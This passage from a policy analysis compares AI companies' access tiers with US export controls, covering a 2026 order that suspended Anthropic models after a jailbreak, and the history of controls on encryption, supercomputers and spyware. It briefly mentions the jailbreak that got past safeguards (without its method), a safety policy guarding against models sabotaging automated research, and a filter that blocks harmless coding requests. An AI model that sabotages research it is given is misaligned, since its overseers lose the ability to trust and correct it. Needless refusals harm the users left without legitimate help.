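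These comparisons are good evidence that the demonstrated behaviour added little danger. They also support an argument from foreign availability, since an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have turned to a Chinese model. But they do not show what else the technique might have enabled, and officials had to decide before anyone had finished testing. Anthropic's first statement also left out the exploit code, which the company disclosed on 30 June.

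The new filter partly supports both sides. Anthropic was able to fix the flaw within weeks, as the administration had wanted, but the fix blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also reports that the government's own researchers at CAISI tested both the old safeguards, whose failure had led to the order, and the new ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

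The disagreement is partly about what a control is for. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says a government can either restrict only models that add to what an adversary can already do, which is Anthropic's test, or restrict any model that has a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the case for the broader approach, which is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may come too late. This is a stronger argument for restricting weights than for restricting hosted access, which Anthropic was able to end within hours.

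The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Outsiders still have little besides Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's account to judge the flaw by.

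Some critics suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling makes the critics' suspicion more reasonable but does not confirm it, because it concerned a different department and a different decision.

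### Reports of Chinese access

The order may also have been partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this claim to one unnamed person and does not identify the group or explain how it got in. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

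Two days later the Washington Post published a more detailed account citing two unnamed White House officials, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that it planned to add to Project Glasswing. Officials then learned that about 50 others already had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links with China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the administration considered export controls at that point but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access. South Korea's three main operators denied involvement.

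Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that both reports describe the same incident, and notes that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, the executive chairman of Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak. If so, Anthropic itself gave access to a customer that the government distrusted, and nobody broke in. It did so before Mythos 5 was released, so the model was presumably the earlier Mythos Preview.

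Better vetting of customers might have prevented the problem, as might an agreement between Anthropic and the government on who does the vetting. Stronger protection against theft would not have prevented it, because the customer had only hosted access.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The order had a much firmer legal basis for restricting the models' weights than for restricting ordinary use of the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Commerce cited. One, § 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an export might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

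The first provision fits the order badly. It would suit a concern about Chinese intelligence better than one about a jailbreak, but the letter named no military-intelligence use and covered nearly every foreigner in the world. If the Canadian engineer's laboratory was Anthropic, the order barred her from both models, although Canada is not a country the provision targets. Commerce's best defence is probably diversion, the risk that a harmless recipient will pass an item to a dangerous one. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "diversion risks". But every foreigner poses that risk in principle, so the same defence would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything.

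According to Just Security, BIS's "is informed" letters usually restrict sales to particular customers, often sales of chips to China, and the breadth of this one is unprecedented. Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said the law did not require one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, did not have to approve it.

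Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House questioned this procedure in a letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence the department had of a military-intelligence risk and whether it had tested competing models against the same standard.

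Even if Commerce could control the models, it still had to show that using one was an export. The letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country and "release" of them to foreign nationals inside it. An engineer who flies to Toronto with the weights on her laptop takes the model out of the country. If she is a foreign national and opens the weights file at her desk in California, she probably receives a release of technology, according to *Harvard Law Review*. The order would have required a licence in both cases, and its legal basis for doing so is fairly strong.

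A user who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and that even briefly seeing an item may not count as a release. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. On this reading, the user's question is not an export, whether it is asked from California or from Toronto. The House's Remote Access Security Act supports this reading, since a bill to cover remote use would hardly be needed if the law already covered it.

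Commerce could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek distil its models. *Harvard Law Review* counters by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. The Canadian engineer can therefore receive a controlled program's object code in California without a deemed export, even if she might be able to reconstruct the source code. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model shouldn't count as a release of the model just because it could be used for distillation.

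This is a good argument about how the rules work, but it does not show that distillation is a small risk. The exclusion for object code also applies only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For her question from Toronto, the stronger point is that no code leaves Anthropic's servers. Distillation takes a great many questions, so limiting their number would have addressed that risk more directly than an order that barred her from asking even one.

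Rozenshtein suggests that the answers themselves may be controlled technology. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives them. On this theory, Anthropic might need a licence to send the engineer certain answers about cyberattacks, but not to help her plan a holiday. But the letter restricted the models and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might help someone build. *Harvard Law Review* adds that answers the model has not yet written are at most "potential access". Rozenshtein himself thinks a blanket ban would have to be justified as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal case would then depend on whether the filters were reliable, which was the fact the two sides disputed most.

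Anthropic might also have relied on the exemption for published software. *Harvard Law Review* finds this plausible, but this argument conflicts with the claim that users never receive the model. Anthropic could use it as a fallback, arguing that if giving someone access releases the model, it had already released Fable 5 to the public. Commerce could reply that nobody was free to copy or share what Anthropic had supposedly published.

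Other laws might not have worked better. ECCN 4E091, which was unenforced but still formally on the control list in June, covered weights but allowed hosted access. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under a different statute, but that statute protects "informational materials", and Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers qualify.

### Effects on staff, allies and security researchers

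Anthropic's foreign employees lost access under the order and regained permission to use Mythos 5 after two weeks. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that such orders would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on AI users' nationality. The Canadian engineer could have met the same obstacle at any company that used Fable 5, even one that did not build models.

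Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. Many were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told US national security agencies to ensure that no company could cut off an AI system they relied on without the government's knowledge and approval. The United States then made Anthropic cut off US allies without warning. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, found it bizarre that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models.

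Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British companies and hospitals were testing. Earlier that month, Europe and Canada had already announced plans to rely less on American technology, and the order gave supporters of those plans a vivid example. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign customers as a warning not to build their future on American AI.

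Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts objected that the order took tools away from defenders. In a letter, they asked the government to lift it and adopt an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. They conceded that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but said they were "not uniquely good". They also argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so withdrawing the best American ones mainly hurt the people who repair software. Their argument is more convincing for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which Anthropic said was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. But Mythos 5's only customers were vetted partners, so the order took the stronger tool away from defenders Anthropic had already screened.

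Some of the harm to defenders continued after the order ended. When Fable 5's new filter blocks a request, the request now goes to the less capable Opus 4.8, and some of these requests are legitimate attempts to find and fix bugs.

### OpenAI's restricted launch

Around the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI launched its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 organisations approved by the White House. Steptoe reports that the list was not public and that organisations could not apply to join it. The German broadcaster DW describes the restriction as a government request, so the government apparently did not need an export order. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

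The launch weakens the theory that the government was only punishing Anthropic, since a competitor faced a similar restriction within weeks. It also shows how the June export order could influence companies that never received a letter. The president's executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

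## How closely do company tiers resemble export controls?

Company tiers resemble export controls most in how they screen customers and differ most in what triggers them. An AI company tightens its protections when a model becomes dangerous enough, regardless of who might misuse it, whereas a government restricts an export largely because of who would receive it and where. The table compares the two systems part by part.

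| Part | Company system | Export control | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capability threshold: a dangerous ability that the company finds or cannot rule out | Control-list entry: a description of the item, combined with its destination | Loose |
| Checks on the recipient | Identity, type of work, ownership and security | End user, intended use and risk of diversion | Close |
| Permission for trusted recipients | Fewer safeguards for approved users and uses | Licence or licence exception, often with conditions | Close, except for appeals |
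| Copies held elsewhere | Security terms for cloud partners | Security conditions for foreign data centres | Close in content, different in enforcement |
| Employees | Limits based on role and need | Deemed exports: limits based on nationality | Weak |
| Rivals with similar models | Clauses that can loosen or tighten the company's duties | Foreign availability, which weakens the case for a control | Partial |

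### Thresholds and control lists

A company has to test a model to learn whether it has reached a capability threshold, and the results may be unclear. Entries on the US control list more often describe features that an exporter can measure or look up, such as the number of training operations in the repealed ECCN 4E091. China's draft catalogue is more like a company threshold, because some of its entries describe what a technology does, such as generating malicious code.

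Under both systems, the company usually makes the first judgement, since exporters normally classify their own products. But an exporter that misclassifies a product and ships it without the required licence can face a civil penalty, even for an honest mistake. Anthropic, by contrast, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework".

Both sets of rules can change quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Bureau of Industry and Security can act just as fast, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it change its rules without consulting the public first. It relied on that power in November for its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

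### Vetting customers

The resemblance is much closer once a company decides who may use a dangerous model. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with a short list of large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

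The US government soon had a large role in the selection. After the June order, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 needed its approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By August, Anthropic was working with the government to expand Glasswing, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Most security teams now apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers:

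- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a software flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and a description of their work.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on computer systems and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. They have to attest to controls such as background checks and show evidence of their expertise, for instance a testing accreditation.
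- Specialized Access covers the riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that depend on the tier. In June, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a few partners. By December, an independent bug hunter with a paid account could apply for access to its successor, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

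Anthropic's reasons for refusing people are similar to those of an export official. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed the risks that someone might divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to give access, and the legal environment in which it operates. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The regulation behind the June order also concerns military intelligence, but only in certain countries, while Anthropic's caution has no geographical limit.

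Approval comes with conditions, as an export licence often does. By default, a customer may use the model only for security work on its own systems. The customer needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to clients, much as the buyer of a controlled item may need permission to pass it on. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let clients prompt the model themselves.

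In August, Anthropic argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harm. It therefore began offering Mythos 5 through tools that return only a specific result, such as a suggested repair for a flaw. An export licence can also restrict how a buyer uses an item, but the government has to rely largely on the buyer's honesty and later checks, whereas a company that hosts a model can enforce the restriction on every request.

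OpenAI announced a similar cybersecurity scheme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026). It now calls the scheme Daybreak and offers two tiers, Blue for individuals and organisations and Red for organisations. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. Organisations with Red need further approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee access to either tier.

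OpenAI has one biology access scheme for its general models and another for GPT-Rosalind, its family of life sciences models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to verify their identity and have a research purpose that fits their mission. For GPT-Rosalind, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three principles: beneficial use, strong governance and safety oversight, and secure, controlled access. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday research and a Research tier for frontier work, with stricter monitoring at the lower tier.

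When OpenAI launched its biology model GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it offered the model only to US customers, without citing any export rule. It opened access to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Anthropic also runs a verification programme for life scientists.

### Bans by ownership

Companies also turn away some customers without assessing them individually. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, even if those companies operate elsewhere. The ban, set out in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), includes any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in such places.

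Anthropic said that Chinese companies had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. It argued that Chinese law could compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees wanted, and that they might distil its models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first time a major US AI company had excluded customers based on who owns them, and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions in revenue.

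Anthropic would refuse to serve a Singapore software firm that was 60% owned by a Chinese company, and the refusal would cover any Canadian engineer who worked there. The ownership test would not exclude a Chinese engineer who worked for a French company in Paris. The June order would have barred both engineers.

Export law also has ownership tests. The Entity List names foreign companies and people that need special licences to receive US goods. BIS published its Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic announced its ban. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the rule extended the Entity List restrictions to foreign affiliates in which listed companies own at least 50%. BIS suspended the rule that November and has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

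Anthropic's ban covers more companies because it applies to those with a Chinese parent even if the parent is not on any government list. BIS came closer to Anthropic's test in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which also considers a customer's ultimate parent, as Morrison Foerster explains.

### What a refused applicant can do

Exporters have a formal right to contest a refusal, while customers of AI companies mostly have to apply again.

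| Scheme | Who decides | Main test | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 for US organisations, from June 2026 | Commerce at first, then Anthropic with the government | A place on the approved list | No published appeal |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, later with the US government | Harm from an attack on the partner's software; security | No published appeal |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | Identity, type of work, security and risk of diversion | Apply again after seven days |
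| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity, risk, intended use and benefit to cybersecurity | Try again if OpenAI offers another attempt |
| OpenAI's biology schemes | OpenAI | Legitimate research, good governance and secure access | No published appeal; for GPT-Rosalind, follow the decision notice or contact support |
| Anthropic's ownership ban | Anthropic | Control from an unsupported region | No published appeal |
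| US export licence | BIS, with other departments | Item, destination, recipient and use | Reply before the final decision, then appeal within Commerce |

Before BIS refuses a licence, it has to tell the applicant why and allow 20 days for a reply. If BIS still refuses, the applicant has 45 days to appeal to a senior Commerce official. Challenging a refusal in court is harder, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review of government agencies. These rights belong to the applicant, usually the seller. A foreign customer who loses access because BIS refused the seller a licence may be no better placed than one an AI company has turned away.

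Applying again can help a refused applicant who has found better evidence, but the same company makes the second decision. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it.

A security researcher complained on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that OpenAI's system had rejected their application even though the identity check had succeeded. Anthropic had approved the researcher at once for its own scheme. Support replied that OpenAI's scheme allowed no retries or appeals. A colleague on the same team got in after trying several devices. This is one person's account, and OpenAI now allows a second attempt in some cases.

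OpenAI has acknowledged a different error, a technical fault in its verification process, and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised but told those users to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

### Cloud partners, staff and rivals

When AI companies place copies of their weights on other companies' machines, they set security terms much as BIS did for foreign data centres in the Diffusion Rule. But BIS required yearly outside certification, while Anthropic relies on its contracts. Anthropic's policy requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to check that major deployment partnerships are consistent with the policy.

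Anthropic can also withhold a service from a partner that doesn't meet a condition, even one that has invested in it. Its Cyber Verification Program normally requires that people can review automated safety warnings. In October, the Bedrock service of Amazon, an Anthropic investor, did not support this, so Anthropic offered the programme there only to customers it had already exempted from its data retention rules.

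The two systems restrict employees quite differently. Anthropic recommends that companies whose AI can automate research restrict even their chief executives and most privileged engineers, because insiders may have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product or may be able to modify a model without permission. Neither danger depends on nationality, but a deemed-export rule does. It could stop the Canadian engineer from opening a file of weights while allowing her American colleague to open it, even if he planned to steal it.

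Deemed exports also raise a problem that role-based limits do not solve. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign employees might reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or AI agent that passes on their requests. A company may know which job titles can use such a tool but not the users' nationalities.

Anthropic's policy has a rough counterpart to foreign availability. If the company concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because other developers' models create much of that risk anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible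 Scaling Officer.

Unlike a test of foreign availability, Anthropic's comparison includes American competitors. Competition can also raise Anthropic's standards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### Domestic misuse, penalties and reach

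Export controls do little about domestic misuse. If an American in Ohio uses a hosted model to plan an attack on a hospital, nothing has left the country and no foreign person has received anything. Export law restricts some of the help Americans can give to foreign weapons programmes, but it is not designed for a domestic attack like this. Anthropic's filters screen requests from inside the United States as well as from abroad.

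Export controls also mostly don't cover what a laboratory does with its own model. A company with only American staff could automate all its AI research inside the United States without exporting anything. It would still cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and Anthropic's policy addresses the danger that the models might sabotage that research.

Company tiers and export controls differ less in practice than in principle. When Anthropic vets customers, it now considers where they operate and whom they serve, as an export official would. The Commerce Department's June order, in turn, resembled a company tier in that it concerned a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and applied to citizens of friendly and hostile countries alike.

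The penalties remain very different. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A company that breaks its own safety policy may lose only its reputation. Anthropic lets employees report breaches anonymously, and its policy requires it to promptly tell its board about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. It may then inform the public but does not have to.

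Some laws give company promises more legal force. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. But Anthropic addresses such laws in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of SB 53.

Contracts bind customers more tightly than these policies bind the companies. An organisation that joins OpenAI's biology scheme must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI treats false information in the application as a material breach of contract. The organisation must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone misuses its access, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

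A company's refusal also binds only that company. A customer whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI or download an open-weight model. But if BIS adds a buyer to the Entity List, every exporter subject to US law has to comply. BIS can also restrict a single company, as it did with Anthropic in the June order, which left competitors free to offer similar models to the same foreign customers.

### Arguments over the comparison

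The best reason to compare the two systems is that export officials have long experience with problems that AI companies now face, such as front companies, hidden owners and buyers who resell what they receive. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed making exports conditional on a security standard, which would join the two systems directly. Anthropic also treats them as complementary, and it called for strong export controls in the announcement of its ownership ban.

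Companies have not copied the way export controls handle refusals. BIS explains a planned refusal and lets the applicant answer, whereas OpenAI won't tell a rejected cybersecurity researcher which check failed. A detailed explanation could help a fraudster pass next time, but a company could give the general ground for a refusal, and have someone outside the original team review it, without revealing how its checks work. Such explanations and reviews would matter more as security work came to depend on these models.

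In a post that the company QA sponsored for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, the writer argues that a government could use such controls to protect its industries or gain leverage in a dispute. The writer does not accuse the US government of doing this to Anthropic, but worries that governments will be more tempted to control a model as it improves research and productivity, even if it has not become more dangerous. In cryptography, the writer says, standards, certification and independent laboratories eventually gave people evidence that products were secure. The writer warns that governments may turn to export controls before AI has comparable institutions.

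Anthropic's ban gives this criticism some support. The company cited a security concern about Chinese intelligence services, but it also objected that firms under Chinese control could use its models to compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. That objection is a reason to want those firms to fall behind even if they use the models safely. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) adds that Amodei has publicly advocated technological sanctions on China.

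This partly conflicts with Anthropic's safety policy, which recommends that countries harmonise their AI rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Refusing a customer over a specific risk of diversion does not rule out cooperating with that customer's government on safety. But China would have less reason to accept common safety rules if it expected the United States to use them to hold back Chinese companies.

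## What do earlier disputes over encryption, computers and spyware show?

Export controls have tended to last when an item was hard to make and few companies made it, and to fail when people could copy the item or build a substitute from ordinary parts. The United States has dealt with both kinds of item before. Model weights are difficult to place in either group because they are very hard to make but very easy to copy.

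### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, US law treated encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a State Department licence. A department official explained that if encryption spread, foreign intelligence targets could more easily hide their communications from the United States. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, quotes the official's statement.

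In practice, companies could export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer testing 10 million keys a second would try them all in about 30 hours, but it would need more than 200 years for a 56-bit key. American companies therefore sold strong encryption at home and a weak version abroad.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program whose encryption was much stronger than the export rules allowed. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached users abroad. US Customs investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges, but even a conviction would not have brought back the copies already abroad.

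The rules also restricted encryption programs on disk but exempted the same code printed on paper. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version back into working software. The Commerce Department kept the exemption for print when it took over export controls on civilian encryption from the State Department at the end of 1996. But it reserved the right to restrict printed code that could easily be scanned into a computer, as the Ninth Circuit noted.

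Faster computers soon made the limits on key length hard to defend. The Commerce Department had begun to allow companies to export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Software companies were complaining about lost sales, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein was winning a lawsuit over his right to publish an encryption program. In January 2000 the government exempted publicly available encryption source code, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Developers only had to notify the government. Companies could export most other products, with keys of any length, after a technical review.

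In *H200*, an essay on the sale of AI chips to China, the technology analyst James Lewis blames the controls for letting foreign companies displace American ones, but adds that US companies dominated internet software after the restrictions ended. This suggests the commercial damage was not permanent. The controls probably did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years, though anyone determined to get PGP could do so. That delay may have helped US intelligence a good deal. The controls also left a weakness that lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the short keys of the 1990s.

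A control on published weights would have the same problem as the control on PGP, because one upload is enough to make them available worldwide. Unlike PGP's source code, though, weights could not be exported as a printed book, because a model with one trillion parameters would fill a billion pages at 1,000 numbers to a page.

### Computers that outran the rules

High-performance computers help states design nuclear weapons and break codes, and help forecasters predict the weather. In the 1990s the US government controlled them by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and buyers there needed a licence for computers above a set speed, which the government kept raising.

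| Date | Licence threshold for tier 3 countries |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling about every 15 months. Even so, it was sometimes out of date on the day it took effect. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that by May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee knew of clusters, or linked ordinary computers, that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Each machine in a cluster was slow enough to export freely. More than a year later, the government set its limit at 28,000 MTOPS. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory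 warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". Los Alamos scientists pointed out that clusters were harder to run than to build, so the controls still made the work of a foreign laboratory somewhat harder.

The government had loosened the rules in 1996 partly because a Stanford University study concluded that such computers could not be controlled. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this. GAO reported that approved licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, as sellers took over some of the checks on customers. In 1997 those checks failed to stop several computers from going without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, according to LegiStorm's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress then required companies to notify Commerce before such sales.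 Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved the export of 4,092 computers to sensitive countries, including 1,924 to China. By GAO's count, only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence.

In 2006 the government stopped using MTOPS. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the measure could not distinguish cheap clusters from specialised supercomputers, which mattered more to national security. The new formula counts trillions of calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, then multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector computers, which specialise in long lists of numbers, and by 0.3 for others. A vector machine therefore reached the 0.75 limit at a raw speed of about 0.83 trillion calculations per second, and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. The bureau chose this limit partly because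 Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's fastest computers.

The limit kept becoming outdated even after the formula improved. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised it again after a report to Congress in 2011, and further increases followed. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list follows the international lists, and this entry was last amended in 2023. Its threshold is 70 weighted teraflops, 93 times the 2006 level. Officials also overlooked some limits. In 2006, one US entry still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386, a 1985 processor.

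A fixed limit on training compute would become outdated in a similar way. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule set its limit for closed weights at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released a month later, was the first model to cross it. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. Under either forecast, both made in 2025, the rule would soon have applied to dozens of models. Setting the limit relative to the largest training run so far would have avoided the need to keep raising it.

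Raising a limit creates a security risk that is easy to miss, because a computer fast enough to help design a warhead is still fast enough after faster ones go on sale. GAO criticised the government on this point in 2000 and asked for more thorough analysis in *Export Controls* (2002). GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised the president for again not fully explaining to Congress how a higher limit would affect security. Wide availability shows that controlling an item is futile, not that the item is harmless, and the same would hold for a model that can help design a pathogen.

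### Spyware and the people who fight it

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control spyware. European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had been selling tools for breaking into phones and computers, and repressive governments had used them against dissidents and journalists.

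The agreement defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. To count, it also had to take or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The control covered the systems that create, deliver and command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It did not cover the software itself, since controlling that would have made anyone with an infected laptop an exporter.

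The European Union adopted the control at the end of 2014. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a US version in May 2015, security researchers objected that the part on technology described their daily work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves it is real by writing an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw. Under the proposal, the researcher could have needed a licence to explain the exploit to the program's maker in Germany or, because of the rule on deemed exports, to a foreign colleague at the next desk. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences.

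The bureau received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and announced in July 2015 that it would write a new version. But the main problem was in the international text, which the United States could not change alone. The US delegation returned to Wassenaar with outside experts, including Katie Moussouris, who in 2026 reviewed Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. In December 2017 the member countries exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks.

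The US issued its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule controls the items but includes a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that permits most sales. The exception is much narrower for government customers in countries of concern. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to break into a system without the owner's permission.

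It is hard to tell how much spyware the control stopped. Italy had given Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak of the company's files exposed its customers. NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware infected phones around the world, was based in Israel, which was outside the Wassenaar group. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, which cut the company off from many American suppliers. The listing was based on NSO's conduct, so it did not require a definition of intrusion software.

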